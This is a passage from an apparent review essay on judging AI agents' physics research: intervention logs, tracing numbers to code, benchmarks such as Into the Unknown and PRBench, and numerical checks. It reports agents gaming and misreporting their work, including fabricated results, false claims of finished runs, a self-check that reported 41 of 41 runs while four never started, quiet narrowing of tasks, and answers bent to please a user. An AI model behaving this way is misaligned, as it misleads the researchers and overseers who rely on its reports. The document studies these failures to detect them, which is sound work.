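| Unexpected effects | Proposed controls, rejected unsuitable measures | Approved fixed definitions, judged whether controls made physical sense | Procedural, perhaps conceptual |
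| Manuscript | Organised results, drafted descriptions | Chose the claims, revised the interpretation | Selection and editing |

Procedural help can change a result greatly. In an early test with 1,000 simulated collisions, the rule that discards muons near other energy appeared to shift the Bell observable by 0.66. With the final definitions and 200,000 collisions, the shift was 0.043 ± 0.019, about fifteen times smaller. People had approved those definitions and authorised the larger sample. Someone who knew nothing about Bell observables could have insisted on both steps, but without them the paper might have reported a large effect that was mostly noise.

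The table is less helpful for the fourth stage. A reviewer who approves every proposal adds no physics, but rejecting one because it makes no physical sense can redirect the whole investigation. Gao and colleagues record only major intervention points, so a reader cannot tell how often people rejected proposals or why. They credit several key steps to "the agentic workflow", which they describe as including human approval. For instance, after a check ruled out one measure of nearby energy, the analysis turned to the quarks produced alongside the Higgs boson. A full log would show who suggested this change, which led to the physical explanation.

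Gao and colleagues also admit that they did not record active human time as the work went on in a form that would allow a controlled measurement, so they claim no speed-up. This is more cautious than Schwartz's tenfold estimate and better justified, because people cannot reliably reconstruct afterwards how long they spent thinking about a plot. The paper even reconstructs the agent's initial instructions from project records. For future tests, the team proposes measuring the number and type of interventions, active researcher time and the share of tasks an agent finishes without asking for help.

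### What a physicist adds

A single case cannot show how the agent would have done alone. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the benchmark *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026). Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that it provides the quantitative evaluation that their own single-run demonstrations do not.

The benchmark has ten tasks from four published searches for new particles by the CMS experiment. Each task names a hypothetical particle process. The agent has to simulate it, apply the selection rules that the paper describes, and predict how many collisions would end up in each bin of a histogram. If *y* is the published number in a bin and *ŷ* is the agent's, the error is

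*d* = √( Σ(*ŷ* − *y*)² / Σ*y*² ),

with both sums over all bins. A perfect prediction scores 0 and a histogram of zeros scores 1. In May 2026, Faroughy and colleagues tested six agents, with three runs per task, a limit of two and a half hours per run, and no human help.

For comparison, a physicist supervised Claude Opus 4.7 on the same tasks. Claude wrote most of the code, while the physicist provided the next step, checked whether results were plausible, and intervened on matters such as the definition of a photon or the correct production rate. The largest error in these supervised reproductions was 0.33, which became the pass mark for the agents working alone. Judged by average error, GPT-5.5 passed three of the ten tasks and Opus 4.7 passed two. The other four agents passed one task between them. These scores date from spring 2026, and stronger models have since appeared.

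On one task, Opus 4.7 working alone had an average error of 11.3. The error was only 0.04 when Faroughy and colleagues compared the shape of the histogram, not its total. The agent had evidently handled the selection well but predicted a total about twelve times too large. Normalization, which converts simulated collisions into an expected number of real ones, caused problems on many tasks. The physicist intervened on normalization, among other things, so a few decisions about conventions may account for much of the benefit of supervision.

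The physicist had an important advantage, because the supervised runs ended with a check against the published values, which the agents working alone could not see. Part of the benefit of supervision may therefore come from knowing that an answer was wrong, which takes no expertise once the right answer is available. The time limit is less likely to explain the benefit, since Opus 4.7 stopped after about 40 minutes on average.

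A better experiment would hide the published values from the physicist too. It would also include a supervisor with no physics training who sees the error score and may only say "try again". If the agent did as well with that supervisor as with the physicist, it would have needed feedback rather than the physicist's expertise.

### Hard cases

Agents often read a file of notes at the start of each session, and people can edit the file between sessions. Such an edit affects every later session but is easy to overlook because it does not appear as a message. Schwartz, for example, added an instruction to show each calculation or admit to not knowing. That was procedural help, whereas a note containing the correct jet function would have been conceptual help.

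Notes from one project can also help agents in the next. *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory* (Lundstrum, 2026) describes notes listing common mistakes for agents to avoid in calculations of the strong force. Once an agent has completed one calculation, the notes work well for similar ones, which then take a few hours and little effort from the user. If a claim is about a single later run, such notes count as help given beforehand, like JFC's conventions. If it is about the whole series, every edit to the notes counts as an intervention.

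Claude tended to stop after finding one error, so Schwartz repeated the request to "check again" until it found nothing new. Anyone could follow this rule without knowing the right answer, and a harness could apply it automatically. But if a person who knew the right answer kept repeating the request until the agent reached it, each repetition would reveal that the current answer was wrong, and the person would select the correct one by stopping. The log therefore has to include the rule for stopping. Repeated requests can also miss errors or produce answers meant to please. At one stage Claude found no more errors although the factorization formula was still wrong, and Schwartz noticed that under pressure it would eventually give whatever answer he seemed to want.

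A person who picks the best of several drafts can contribute a great deal without sending the agent any messages. Suppose that each independent attempt has a 20% chance of being right. The chance that at least one of five is right is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A physicist who can recognize a correct draft therefore raises the success rate from 20% to about 67%, while choosing at random would leave it at 20%. If an automatic test makes the choice, the 67% is the success rate of the agent and the test combined. This calculation doesn't apply to Schwartz's 110 drafts, which were successive revisions of one paper.

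Hints from another AI model are harder to classify. When GPT solved the integral for the soft function, no person supplied the mathematics, so the result still supports a claim about what AI systems can do, but not about what Claude can do alone. Who asked for the hint also matters. If the harness consults a second model automatically, that model is part of the system. In Schwartz's project, a physicist decided which problem to pass on and which answer to trust. Agreement between models was not enough to show that an answer was right, since he found cases in which Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed the same terms.

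### What an intervention log should contain

Menzo and colleagues include researcher interventions in their list of what a complete record of a run should preserve, along with the prompts, the software versions and how the run ended. Some papers already publish part of this, such as Huang's table of interventions. A log that lets readers apply the two questions needs more detail. For each intervention, it should give:

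- the time, the person, and the exact words or the exact change to a file;
- what the agent had just done, why the person stepped in, and whether that person had seen a reference value;
- the time spent, including reading and checking beforehand (Schwartz's eighteen words took seconds to type and hours to justify);
- which results changed afterwards;
- the kind of help and the answers to the two questions, preferably from a physicist outside the project.

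The trace can supply the times, words and file changes automatically, even for a project with 51,248 messages. People have to write down their reasons and their hours as they work. The log also needs some entries for the project as a whole:

- approvals and refusals, with the reasons for each refusal;
- every version of the notes and instructions;
- questions to other AI models, their answers, and who passed them on;
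- all runs and drafts, including discarded ones, and the rule for choosing between them;
- the differences between the agent's last draft and the published paper;
- a saved copy of the agent's files and conversation from just before each diagnostic or conceptual intervention, so that other researchers can continue the run without it.

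## Whether the reported work was done

An intervention log records what people contributed, but it cannot show whether the agent did the calculations reported in its paper. A language model can write a convincing table of results without doing the calculation, so the evidence has to come from the files the run produced.

### Tracing a number back to its calculation

According to Menzo and colleagues, the provenance of a number, its path back to a calculation, should identify the operations behind the result, their inputs, the software versions and the computing environment. Suppose that a paper gives 4.52 seconds as the time a ball takes to fall 100 metres. A reader can check this number in five steps:

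1. Find the output file that contains 4.52. If there is none, the number may be a fabrication.
2. Find the log of the run that wrote the file, and check that the run finished.
3. Find the version of the code that ran. Agents revise their code often, so the version published with the paper may not be the one that produced the number.
4. Compare the input settings, such as *g* and the length of the time step, with those in the paper.
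5. Run that version again with those settings. The answer should be 4.52 again, or agree within the statistical error if the calculation uses random numbers and nobody kept the seeds.

*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every numerical claim trace back to code the agent ran, because a model that does the arithmetic itself may make up the result. It also recommends that the record show which numbers came from the literature, which from the user and which from a measurement.

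Checking the settings can expose a misleading result even when every number came from a real run. In one of the traces that Lee and colleagues published with *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 developed a new way to describe an atom's surroundings in simulations of metals and reported that it ran 1.6 times as fast as the standard method. But the new method had used eight processor threads and the standard one had used one. The agent found this mistake itself and repeated the measurement. With one thread each, the new method took 276 microseconds per atom and time step and the standard one took 297, an advantage of about 8%.

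Statements in words also need to be traced to the evidence. The same agent left an outdated explanation in its paper beside new numbers that contradicted it. It had concluded that the paper and the evidence could not become inconsistent, because a script copied every number from the logs into the paper. In another project, Claude Opus 5 wrote a script to catch outdated numbers, but the script searched for digits and missed the word "three".

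### Four kinds of false report

A broken path can mean several things, and some are much worse than others.

- Fabrication: no calculation produced the number. The agent types 4.52 into the table, or writes a program that prints 4.52 whatever the input.
- Mismatch between paper and code: the agent ran a calculation, but a different one from the one in the paper. In one paper by Claude Fable 5, a certain weight equals 1 throughout, while the commands in the trace set it to 0.5.
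- False claim of completed work: the agent reports runs that never started or never finished. Claude Fable 5 once announced that all 65 planned runs were complete while twelve were still going, though it later noticed and waited for them.
- Quiet narrowing: the agent does a smaller or easier task and presents it as the original one.

Narrowing a task is dishonest only if the agent hides it. When Claude Fable 5 found that its computer had 61 GB of memory instead of the 128 GB it had planned for, it halved the size of a required test and recorded the reason in its log. Someone who reads the log is not deceived, but the agent still did less than the task required.

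One project can contain several of these problems. Claude Opus 4.8 had to test a quantum algorithm on four problems, each with two arrangements of qubits. For two of the problems, it skipped the compute-intensive runs on one arrangement, arguing that they would give the same results as runs it already had, and copied those results into the table. The argument was reasonable, since the agent had confirmed it on the other two problems, and the substitution is recorded in the log. But in its final summary, the agent marked all eight combinations as passed after a check that covered only four.

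Earlier studies found that false reports were common. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers by AI agents, cites MLR-Bench, a 2025 machine learning research benchmark on which coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases inspected. That figure can include honest mistakes as well as fabrication. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none of the successes could be verified. The gap between claimed and verified success closed only when the harness required verification. In physics, some agents on PRBench made up their outputs, and there have been smaller distortions too, such as the curve that Claude smoothed for Schwartz.

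### *Into the Unknown*

Lee and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on more recent agents. They asked ten scientists, mostly at US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to their own papers. Each follow-up had to be something nobody had published and that would deserve publication if done well. The 15 tasks include finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, and mapping where a theory of crossed laser beams in a plasma stops agreeing with detailed simulations. About half are exploratory, so the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

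Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification of the task and the conditions for success. It could use the internet and had no time limit. The harness restarted it up to five times so that it could review and improve its work. At the end it had to submit a paper, the code and the logs. The grading checks three conditions:

- Integrity: the submission contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims, and the numbers in the paper trace back to the logs.
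- Completeness: the paper, code and required records are all there.
- Sufficiency: the work meets the standard that the scientist set for a successful follow-up.

Each condition consists of many items. Under strict grading, a submission must pass every item to meet a condition. Lee and colleagues also report a more lenient grading, which requires 90% of the items. The table covers all 135 submissions. Apart from the percentages, its figures are numbers of papers out of 15 per agent.

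| Model | Integrity items passed | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
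| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under strict grading, none of the 135 submissions met all three conditions or fully met the scientists' standard, and 114 failed the integrity condition. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, met the conditions for both integrity and completeness.

The integrity failures fall into seven types, and one submission can have several:

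| Type of failure | Submissions (of 135) |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Data reserved for the final test used during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported results for the existing method | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

Only two submissions, by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, presented results that could be called invented in the plainest sense, meaning that a number was written directly into the code. Far more often, the agent did real work and then described it wrongly. That is less alarming than fabrication, but either would mislead someone who read only the paper. The counts do not show how large the errors were.

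Newer models did much better. Claude Opus 5 passed 59.5% of the integrity items and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90.4%, so the figure of 114 applies to a particular group of models and will soon be out of date. More time would probably not have helped. Lee and colleagues compared papers by the same agent and found almost no association between the hours spent and the share of integrity items passed.

### The checker that reported 41 of 41

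In one task, Claude Fable 5 had to improve a quantum algorithm by replacing a mathematical function called a kernel. It wrote a plan to test four families of kernels at two settings of a parameter, 6 and 7. The program it wrote to launch the experiments included only setting 7, so the four runs at setting 6 never started.

Later, the agent wrote a second program to check that all the experiments were complete. The program took its list of expected runs from the launcher, found an output file for each one, and reported 41 of 41 runs complete. The plan had 45 runs, but the launcher had left out four of them, so the check could not detect that they were missing. The agent repeated the check in later reviews and got the same result each time.

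A provenance check that starts from the numbers in the paper would also miss this, because all 41 results have output files, logs and code behind them, and the four missing experiments have no numbers to trace. A reader therefore also needs to go through the original plan and look for the output of each planned experiment. This only works if the agent wrote the plan before the runs and did not edit it afterwards, which is why the benchmark requires a dated plan file.

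Lee and colleagues did not classify the omission as narrowing because nothing in the trace shows that the agent decided to drop the four runs. The finished paper would look the same whether or not the agent had made that decision.

### How agents checked their own work

To find out why submissions failed, Lee and colleagues examined 64 traces from an earlier set of 105 submissions. Their text mentions nine agents, but the list of traces contains only seven. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are missing, so these results do not cover two of the three agents that did best on integrity. The team looked for three behaviours:

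- Lenient self-verification, in 58 of the 64 traces: the agent treats a limited check as proof that it has met a broader requirement.
- Insufficient backtracking, in 34: the agent recognizes that it has missed a requirement, then documents the shortfall instead of fixing it.
- Self-directed scope reduction, in 21: the agent replaces required work with something smaller or easier, without permission.

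Lenient checks often tested the paper's form rather than its content. Claude Opus 4.8 counted typesetting errors, placeholders and a few outdated phrases, then announced that every check had passed. It later discovered that a table listed only 17 of the 27 features its method used. Reading the finished text in full then turned up nine substantive errors that the automatic searches had missed.

The behaviours were more common in some models than in others. Lenient self-verification appeared in only six of the 12 traces from GPT-5.6 Sol, but in all 52 from the other six models. Scope reduction appeared in 12 of the 17 traces from models whose weights anyone can download, and in nine of the other 47.

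The count of 58 traces includes mistakes that the agents later repaired, such as the announcement about the 65 runs, so it doesn't mean that 91% of the papers were dishonest. An agent can also report honestly despite insufficient backtracking. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, acknowledged that its new method missed the target for data efficiency and did worse than the existing one on three further metals. It then wrote the paper around those results without hiding the failure, though a scientist might have wanted it to keep trying.

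The audit team chose the three behaviours in advance, and Claude Opus 5 searched the traces for them. Three of the researchers then checked its findings separately. They agreed on 156 of the 192 judgments and settled the other 36 by discussion. This makes the individual findings fairly reliable, but a search for three behaviours cannot show whether they caused the failures. Five submissions failed even though their traces contained none of the three.

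### How reliable was the judge?

GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, including its own, and an item passed only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings. Lee and colleagues do not report how another judge would have ranked the agents, so GPT-6 Astra's lead is less certain than it appears in the table. Four of GPT-6 Astra's papers failed on integrity, but the seven types of failure account for at most two of them. This may be because tied votes counted as failures.

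AI also helped write the rubrics. Claude Opus 5 drafted them and the task specifications from the scientists' short proposals, and the scientists then made 112 edits. They evidently read the drafts carefully, since some of the edits changed the task considerably. One scientist made two compulsory goals optional, and another corrected the draft's account of what the original paper had shown.

Some problems remained, as the notes on individual traces show:

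- In a task on molecular energies, three repeated training runs met the minimum in the specification but not the rubric's highest tier.
- In a task on forces between atoms, the calibration data were missing from the agent's workspace, and the rules forbade it to generate replacements.
- In the task on simulating metals, the judge marked a paper down for missing configurations, but independent checks contradicted this.

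Problems like these matter more under strict grading, because a single wrong mark is enough to fail a submission.

Lee and colleagues compared the judge with human scientists, who each reviewed three anonymous follow-ups to their own paper, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The rubrics covered all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, and the judge agreed with every one. The rubrics also covered 94% of the 133 major weaknesses the scientists listed, and the judge agreed with 83% of those covered. Of the 73 criticisms of scientific quality and impact, the rubrics covered 75%, and the judge agreed with 64% of those covered.

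This is good evidence that the judge detects many of the faults that experts find, but poor evidence about false alarms. The comparison starts from the experts' criticisms, so a judge that failed everything would match all of them. The scientists also answered questions about the papers, not the code and logs, so nobody outside the team has directly confirmed the count of 114 integrity failures, although the human review of the traces gives it some support.

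The judge was fairly consistent. In a test on 52 submissions, GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 45 of them. Claude Opus 5.5, tested as an alternative judge, did so for 36. If the same proportion holds for all 135 submissions, about 18 of GPT-6 Astra's verdicts could change from one grading to the next. Even if all 18 were failures that should have been passes, 96 submissions would still fail. Random variation therefore cannot explain why so many submissions failed, but a systematic bias could.

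The submissions and traces are public, so other researchers can test for such a bias by applying a new rubric or a new judge to them, without running the agents again. Menzo and colleagues call this post-hoc grading.

### Is the strict standard fair?

Requiring an agent to pass every item makes small differences between agents look large. Suppose an integrity rubric has 19 independent items, 19 being the number of integrity rules one agent counted in its specification. An agent that passes 97.8% of items would then pass all 19 about 65% of the time, while one that passes 90.4% would pass all 19 about 15% of the time. The actual shares for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were 73% and 27%, fairly close to these estimates.

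For integrity, I would still expect a strict standard from any journal, since one invented result is enough to discredit a paper.

Completeness is more debatable. Of the 135 submissions, 128 had inadequate files or records, such as a missing plan or missing logs for repeated runs, but many papers by human researchers would fail the same test. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies of language models. None of those that could be run reproduced fully. Lee and colleagues graded no human papers, so the agents' score of zero can't be compared with a human one.

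The strict rule is not the main reason for that zero, because even under the 90% rule the separate counts imply that at most eight submissions could have met all three conditions: four by GPT-6 Astra, three by Claude Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also had the requirements from the start, which people writing an ordinary paper do not. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of whether an agent can follow a demanding specification and report truthfully on the outcome, but it cannot show that agents' papers are less trustworthy than people's.

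Agents do not always oversell their work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents started with more marketable claims but replaced them with negative results. Seven of 11 survey respondents had expected the agent to cherry-pick. The agent also supplied a single script that reproduced every result. The papers were still poor. Both exceeded the conference's page limit, and one had no figures in its main text.

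### Checks by a separate agent

An agent that reviews its own work tends to repeat its assumptions. Reed and colleagues therefore recommend giving the review to separate agents that have not seen the first agent's reasoning, preferably on a different model. Their framework, PhysKit, follows this principle, but they leave precise measurement of its performance to future work.

A separate agent given only the plan and the output files could compare them and find the four missing kernel runs. If it also received and trusted the first agent's checking program, it would report 41 of 41 as well. Hiding the first agent's reasoning is therefore not enough, because its scripts and summaries also contain its assumptions.

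*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) directly tests such checks. The researchers took 50 claims from each of three research agents and altered 25 of them to make the results look better, repeating this with five different selections. Auditing agents then had to identify the false claims and cite evidence from the trace. DiscoveryAgent's auditors did better on its own traces than general coding agents did on the other two systems' traces. The coding agents, for example, caught inflated scores for rare categories in only seven of nine cases. Because both the auditors and the traces differed, the comparison cannot show whether DiscoveryAgent has better auditors or just tidier records.

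*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the provenance check. Its system, ReAgent, extracts the claims from a paper, checks the code for the methods and settings the paper describes (a static audit), and reruns the relevant experiments (a dynamic audit). The static audit takes little compute and can reveal that the agent never implemented a method the paper describes. Only the dynamic audit can show that the code produces the reported number, but for a large physics simulation it may take as much compute as the original run.

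An auditor that reads only the paper is much less useful. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites studies in which automated reviewers overrated papers written by language models and marked down statements that point out risks. An agent that revises its paper to satisfy such a reviewer has a reason to delete honest statements about risks.

Separate agents can also make the same mistake, as when Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed the same terms in Schwartz's calculation. The altered claims in the DiscoveryAgent test all contradicted the trace, which makes them easier to find than an error in the calculation itself. A provenance check would also miss the mistyped *g* in the bowling ball program if the paper gave the same wrong value.

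## Whether the numbers are right

A number from a real, fully logged calculation can still be wrong, like the fall time from the bowling ball program with the mistyped *g*. Physicists and numerical analysts have a standard set of checks for such errors. Each check detects only some kinds of error, so a reader needs to know which checks an agent ran and which errors they could have detected.

### Convergence

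A convergence test shows whether the answer settles. With three or more step sizes, it also gives an estimate of the remaining error and shows whether the method is as accurate as its mathematics predicts.

Suppose a program calculates how long a pendulum takes to swing back and forth, expressed as a multiple of the time it takes for very small swings.

| Time step *h* (seconds) | Result | Change |
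|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0480 | |
| 0.2 | 1.0120 | 0.0360 |
| 0.1 | 1.0030 | 0.0090 |

For most methods, once the steps are small enough, the result follows the formula

*f*(*h*) = *f*₀ + *C h*ᵖ,

where *f*₀ is the exact solution of the equation, *C* is a constant and *p* is the order of the method. Halving the step divides the error by 2ᵖ. The formula has three unknowns, so three runs are enough to find them. The two changes in the table are

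*f*(0.4) − *f*(0.2) = *C* × 0.2ᵖ × (2ᵖ − 1),

*f*(0.2) − *f*(0.1) = *C* × 0.1ᵖ × (2ᵖ − 1).

Dividing the first by the second leaves 2ᵖ. Here 0.0360 / 0.0090 = 4, so *p* is 2. The error remaining at the smallest step is *C* × 0.1ᵖ, which equals 0.0090 / (4 − 1) = 0.0030. Subtracting it from the last result gives *f*₀ = 1.0030 − 0.0030 = 1.0000. Numerical analysts call this Richardson extrapolation. A fourth run with a step of 0.05 would test the formula, which predicts a result of 1.0008.

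The observed order is a useful test of the code. If a method that should be second order gives a ratio of 2 instead of 4, the program probably contains a mistake, often at a boundary or in the first step. If there is no mistake, the steps are still too large for the formula to hold. The bowling ball program used a first-order method, with an error of about half the time step.

When an equation has no known solution, programmers can test their program with the method of manufactured solutions. They choose a function, add a term to the equation that makes the function an exact solution, and check that the program's output converges to it at the expected order.

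Convergence checks don't show that the program solves the right equation. If the pendulum is released from the horizontal, its period should be 1.1803 times the small-swing period. The program gives 1.0000 because it uses the textbook equation for small swings, in which the restoring force is proportional to the angle and not to its sine. The order of convergence is still 2 and the extrapolation is still clean, although each refinement moves the result further from the correct answer.

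Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe a real case of this kind in *PAPERBENCHX*. Their benchmark has 93 tasks in which agents reproduce published results with specialized scientific software. In one, Claude Opus 5 simulated two versions of an eight-element smartphone antenna. It divided the space around each into more than half a million cells, and the last refinement changed the calculated signals by less than 0.01. By the usual standard, both simulations had converged, but neither reproduced the published reflection at 3.45 GHz.

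An iterative method can also converge to the wrong solution of the right equation. *PRBench*, the physics benchmark from March 2026, found runs in which poor starting values or step sizes led to a plausible but physically incorrect solution. Rerunning the method from several starting points can expose this error.

Quantities other than time and space also need refining. Many quantum calculations build the unknown wave function from a limited set of known functions, called a basis, and the physicist adds functions until the energy stops changing. Simulations of liquids and solids need a large enough box. Each setting needs its own test, because a result that has stopped changing as one is refined may still change a lot with another. *FrontierPhysics* describes a battery task in which GPT-6 Astra used too coarse a mesh for a surface full of holes. Its models, which also had badly chosen constants,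 then failed at other currents and temperatures.

The resolution a calculation needs depends on the accuracy required. In a task on two-phase flow, one run may have stopped too early because the instructions didn't specify the required accuracy, and the reviewers counted this omission as a fault in the task.

### Limits, conservation laws and units

Testing the faulty pendulum program on a case with a known answer would reveal the error if the case is well chosen. A pendulum released from almost upright is a good choice, because its period should be extremely long and the program would still give 1. Very small swings are a poor choice, because the wrong equation is accurate there.

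Checking conservation of energy would also expose the mistake. With the correct formula for the pendulum's height, the total energy in the faulty solution rises by 23% from the top of the swing to the bottom. But if the program calculates the energy with the same small-swing approximation, the total stays constant. An agent that derives its check from its own equations can easily make this error.

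One of the public tasks in *PAPERBENCHX* asks for several such checks together. The agent has to simulate light falling on a stack of thin layers with slots cut through it, and find the wavelengths at which the structure resonates. It must supply:

- a run without slots, which leaves a plain stack of layers that has an exact solution;
- evidence that the reflected and transmitted light account for the light that went in;
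- resonances from the spectrum that agree with those from a separate calculation of how trapped light decays;
- records of what happened when it refined the grid.

Symmetries can be used for similar tests. In another task, the agents simulated a device that passes light into a chip and is meant to work the same way for both polarizations. GPT-6 Astra completed every required run, but for one polarization and device length it got a coupling of only 0.047. A result so far from the design's purpose should have prompted a closer look. But symmetry checks have limits, as Huang's manganese telluride result showed.

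A unit check confirms that both sides of an equation, and all the terms in a sum, have the same units. Normalization needs a separate check because a wrong overall factor doesn't change the shape of a curve. The particle physics prediction that was about twelve times too large had almost the right shape. The total for a prediction of this kind can be roughly estimated in one line by multiplying the number of collisions produced by the fraction that passes the selection. This estimate will not catch an error in the production rate.

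Another useful check is to run the agent's program on data that lack the signal it is meant to measure. A *FrontierPhysics* task asked for a distance scale that sound waves in the early universe left in the distribution of galaxies. The programs GPT-6 Astra wrote returned a precise value even for data without any trace of these waves, so the precision was not evidence of a detection. Grosso and colleagues consider such tests on simulated data, where the truth is known in advance, a major advantage of fundamental physics, but they warn that faults in the simulation can bias the whole analysis.

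### Statistical error

Some calculations average over random samples, and their results come with a statistical error. For *N* independent samples with standard deviation *s*, the error of the average is *s*/√*N*. In many simulations, however, each sample is a slightly altered copy of the one before, so it adds little new information. The error is then

*s* × √(2τ/*N*),

where τ, the autocorrelation time, measures how many steps the simulation takes to forget its earlier state. Take 10,000 samples with a standard deviation of 1. If they were independent, the error would be 0.01. If τ is 50, they are worth only 100 independent samples, and the error is 0.1. An agent that uses the simpler formula would report an error bar ten times too small, and the program would finish normally.

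The usual remedy is to group consecutive samples into blocks, average each block and calculate the error from the spread of the block averages. The estimated error grows as the blocks get longer, then levels off at roughly the true error. Running several simulations from different starting points gives a further check, since a simulation that gets stuck can look very stable.

The same problem affects the agents' scores. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 27.4% of its 168 runs on *FrontierPhysics*, with a margin of error of 6.7 points either way if the runs are treated as independent. But the 168 runs are three attempts at each of 56 tasks, and an agent that passes a task once is likely to pass it again. If every run had the same independent chance of success, Opus 5.5 would have passed all three attempts on about one task, but it did so on eight. When You and colleagues allowed for this, the margin grew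 to about 9.5 points, which makes the 168 runs about as informative as 85 independent ones. With the wider margin, Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra could be due to chance.

### A second implementation

Writing the program again and comparing the results can expose mistakes that nobody thought to look for. This used to take a lot of work, but agents have made it much easier. How much the agreement proves depends on what the two programs share. A second programmer who is given the small-swing equation will also get 1.0000 for the pendulum, while one who is told only that it starts from the horizontal has a chance of getting the correct value, 1.1803. The second implementation should therefore start from the physical problem, preferably with a different method and a different author.

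An agent that checks its own work often isn't checking it independently. In one run on a chemical physics task, GPT-6 Astra checked its results with the same model that had produced them. Comparing results with a published value avoids this problem, although published values can also be wrong.

### *PRBench*

*PRBench* measures how often agents get the numbers right when they have a published paper to follow. More than 20 research groups at Peking University's School of Physics contributed its 30 tasks, which range from quantum optics and plasma physics to nuclear physics and general relativity. The paper reports 11 subfields, though its table lists 13. The groups chose papers whose main results depend on substantial computation and that describe their methods in enough detail to follow. An expert reproduced each paper first, so the targets were known to be achievable.

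The agent received the full paper and instructions on what to deliver, and had to write the code from scratch. It worked in an isolated environment with 2–8 GB of memory and a time limit that ranged from 13 minutes to six hours. It submitted its data as tables of numbers, because automatic graders often misread graphs. A grading agent then compared the submission with the expert's code and data. Every agent attempted each task three times.

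The overall score has four parts. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

| Part | Weight | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex | Four other models in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the method | 5% | 78 | 72 | 51–63 |
| Correctness of the code | 30% | 43 | 36 | 16–22 |
| Accuracy of the data | 60% | 21 | 16 | 9–11 |
| Completeness | 5% | 92 | 90 | 67–86 |
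| Overall | | 34 | 28.5 | 18–21 |

The four other models were Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Minimax 2.7 and GLM-5. A run counted as an end-to-end success only if all four parts scored above 90%, and no agent achieved this on any task.

The best agent could describe a paper's method fairly well and almost always delivered the required files, but it scored only 21% on data. Someone who judged it by its written explanation and the list of files would have greatly overrated it. If the four parts had counted equally, it would have scored 58.5% overall. The heavy weight on data is reasonable for a test of reproduction, since the purpose is to obtain the published numbers.

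These scores are more than eight months old, which is a long time for agents, and no newer *PRBench* scores appear to have been published. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, and the benchmark included no Anthropic models. The table describes the agents of early 2026, so quoting it as the current state of the field would be misleading.

The best recent comparison is *PAPERBENCHX*, from October 2026. Of its 93 tasks, 70 are in electromagnetics and photonics, and the rest are in chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. The judges deleted all of each agent's output files, reran its code and counted only the results of the rerun. GPT-6 Astra came first with an average score of 59%. It scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on 13 tasks. On 71 tasks, none of the ten agents reached the threshold.

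The tasks and marking differ too much for the rise from 34% to 59% to measure progress, but the agents were weakest at a similar stage. GPT-6 Astra scored 73% for setting up the model, 69% for running it and 53% for the analysis and the evidence behind the final claim. Across all agents, 304 attempts scored at least 80% on both earlier stages, but only 53 of those were full reproductions.

### Silent errors in *PRBench*

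The most widespread failure in *PRBench* was that an agent described an equation correctly but made a small mistake in the code. The program often still finished without an error message. Four of the benchmark's examples show which checks would have helped.

One task was to calculate a susceptibility, which measures how strongly a material responds to a disturbance. The calculation adds up contributions from several kinds of interaction between electrons, called channels. The agent left out a factor of *i*, the square root of −1, in one channel, and every value in the result became NaN ("not a number"), which a computer returns for undefined operations such as 0/0.

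A one-line test for NaN would have stopped the program but not found the cause. To find it, the agent could have calculated each channel separately in a simple case with a known answer. A factor of *i* turns real numbers into imaginary ones, so the faulty channel should have stood out. Newer agents still need such tests. Kimi K3 had the highest score for its model on the polarization task in *PAPERBENCHX*, but one set of its final results was NaN. Wu and colleagues recommend testing a single case before starting a large series of runs, and stopping the analysis when a NaN appears.

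**A missing `fftshift`.** Another task was to reconstruct a very short laser pulse from its spectrum. The program uses a fast Fourier transform, which converts between frequencies and times. The standard routine stores the value for time zero first, then the values for positive times, then those for negative times. `fftshift` swaps the two halves to put time zero in the middle. The agent left it out, which moved the centre of the pulse from time zero to −500 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so the intensity was practically zero in the time window the task asked for.

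Checking conservation of energy over the full time range would not have revealed the swapped halves, because swapping them moves the energy without changing the total. The right check is a known limiting case, an unaltered pulse, which should come out centred at zero with its original length. The agent had also overestimated the pulse's chirp, the change of frequency during the pulse, by factors of 20 and 62. There is an exact formula for the length of a chirped pulse with a simple bell shape, and checking against it would have exposed both errors.

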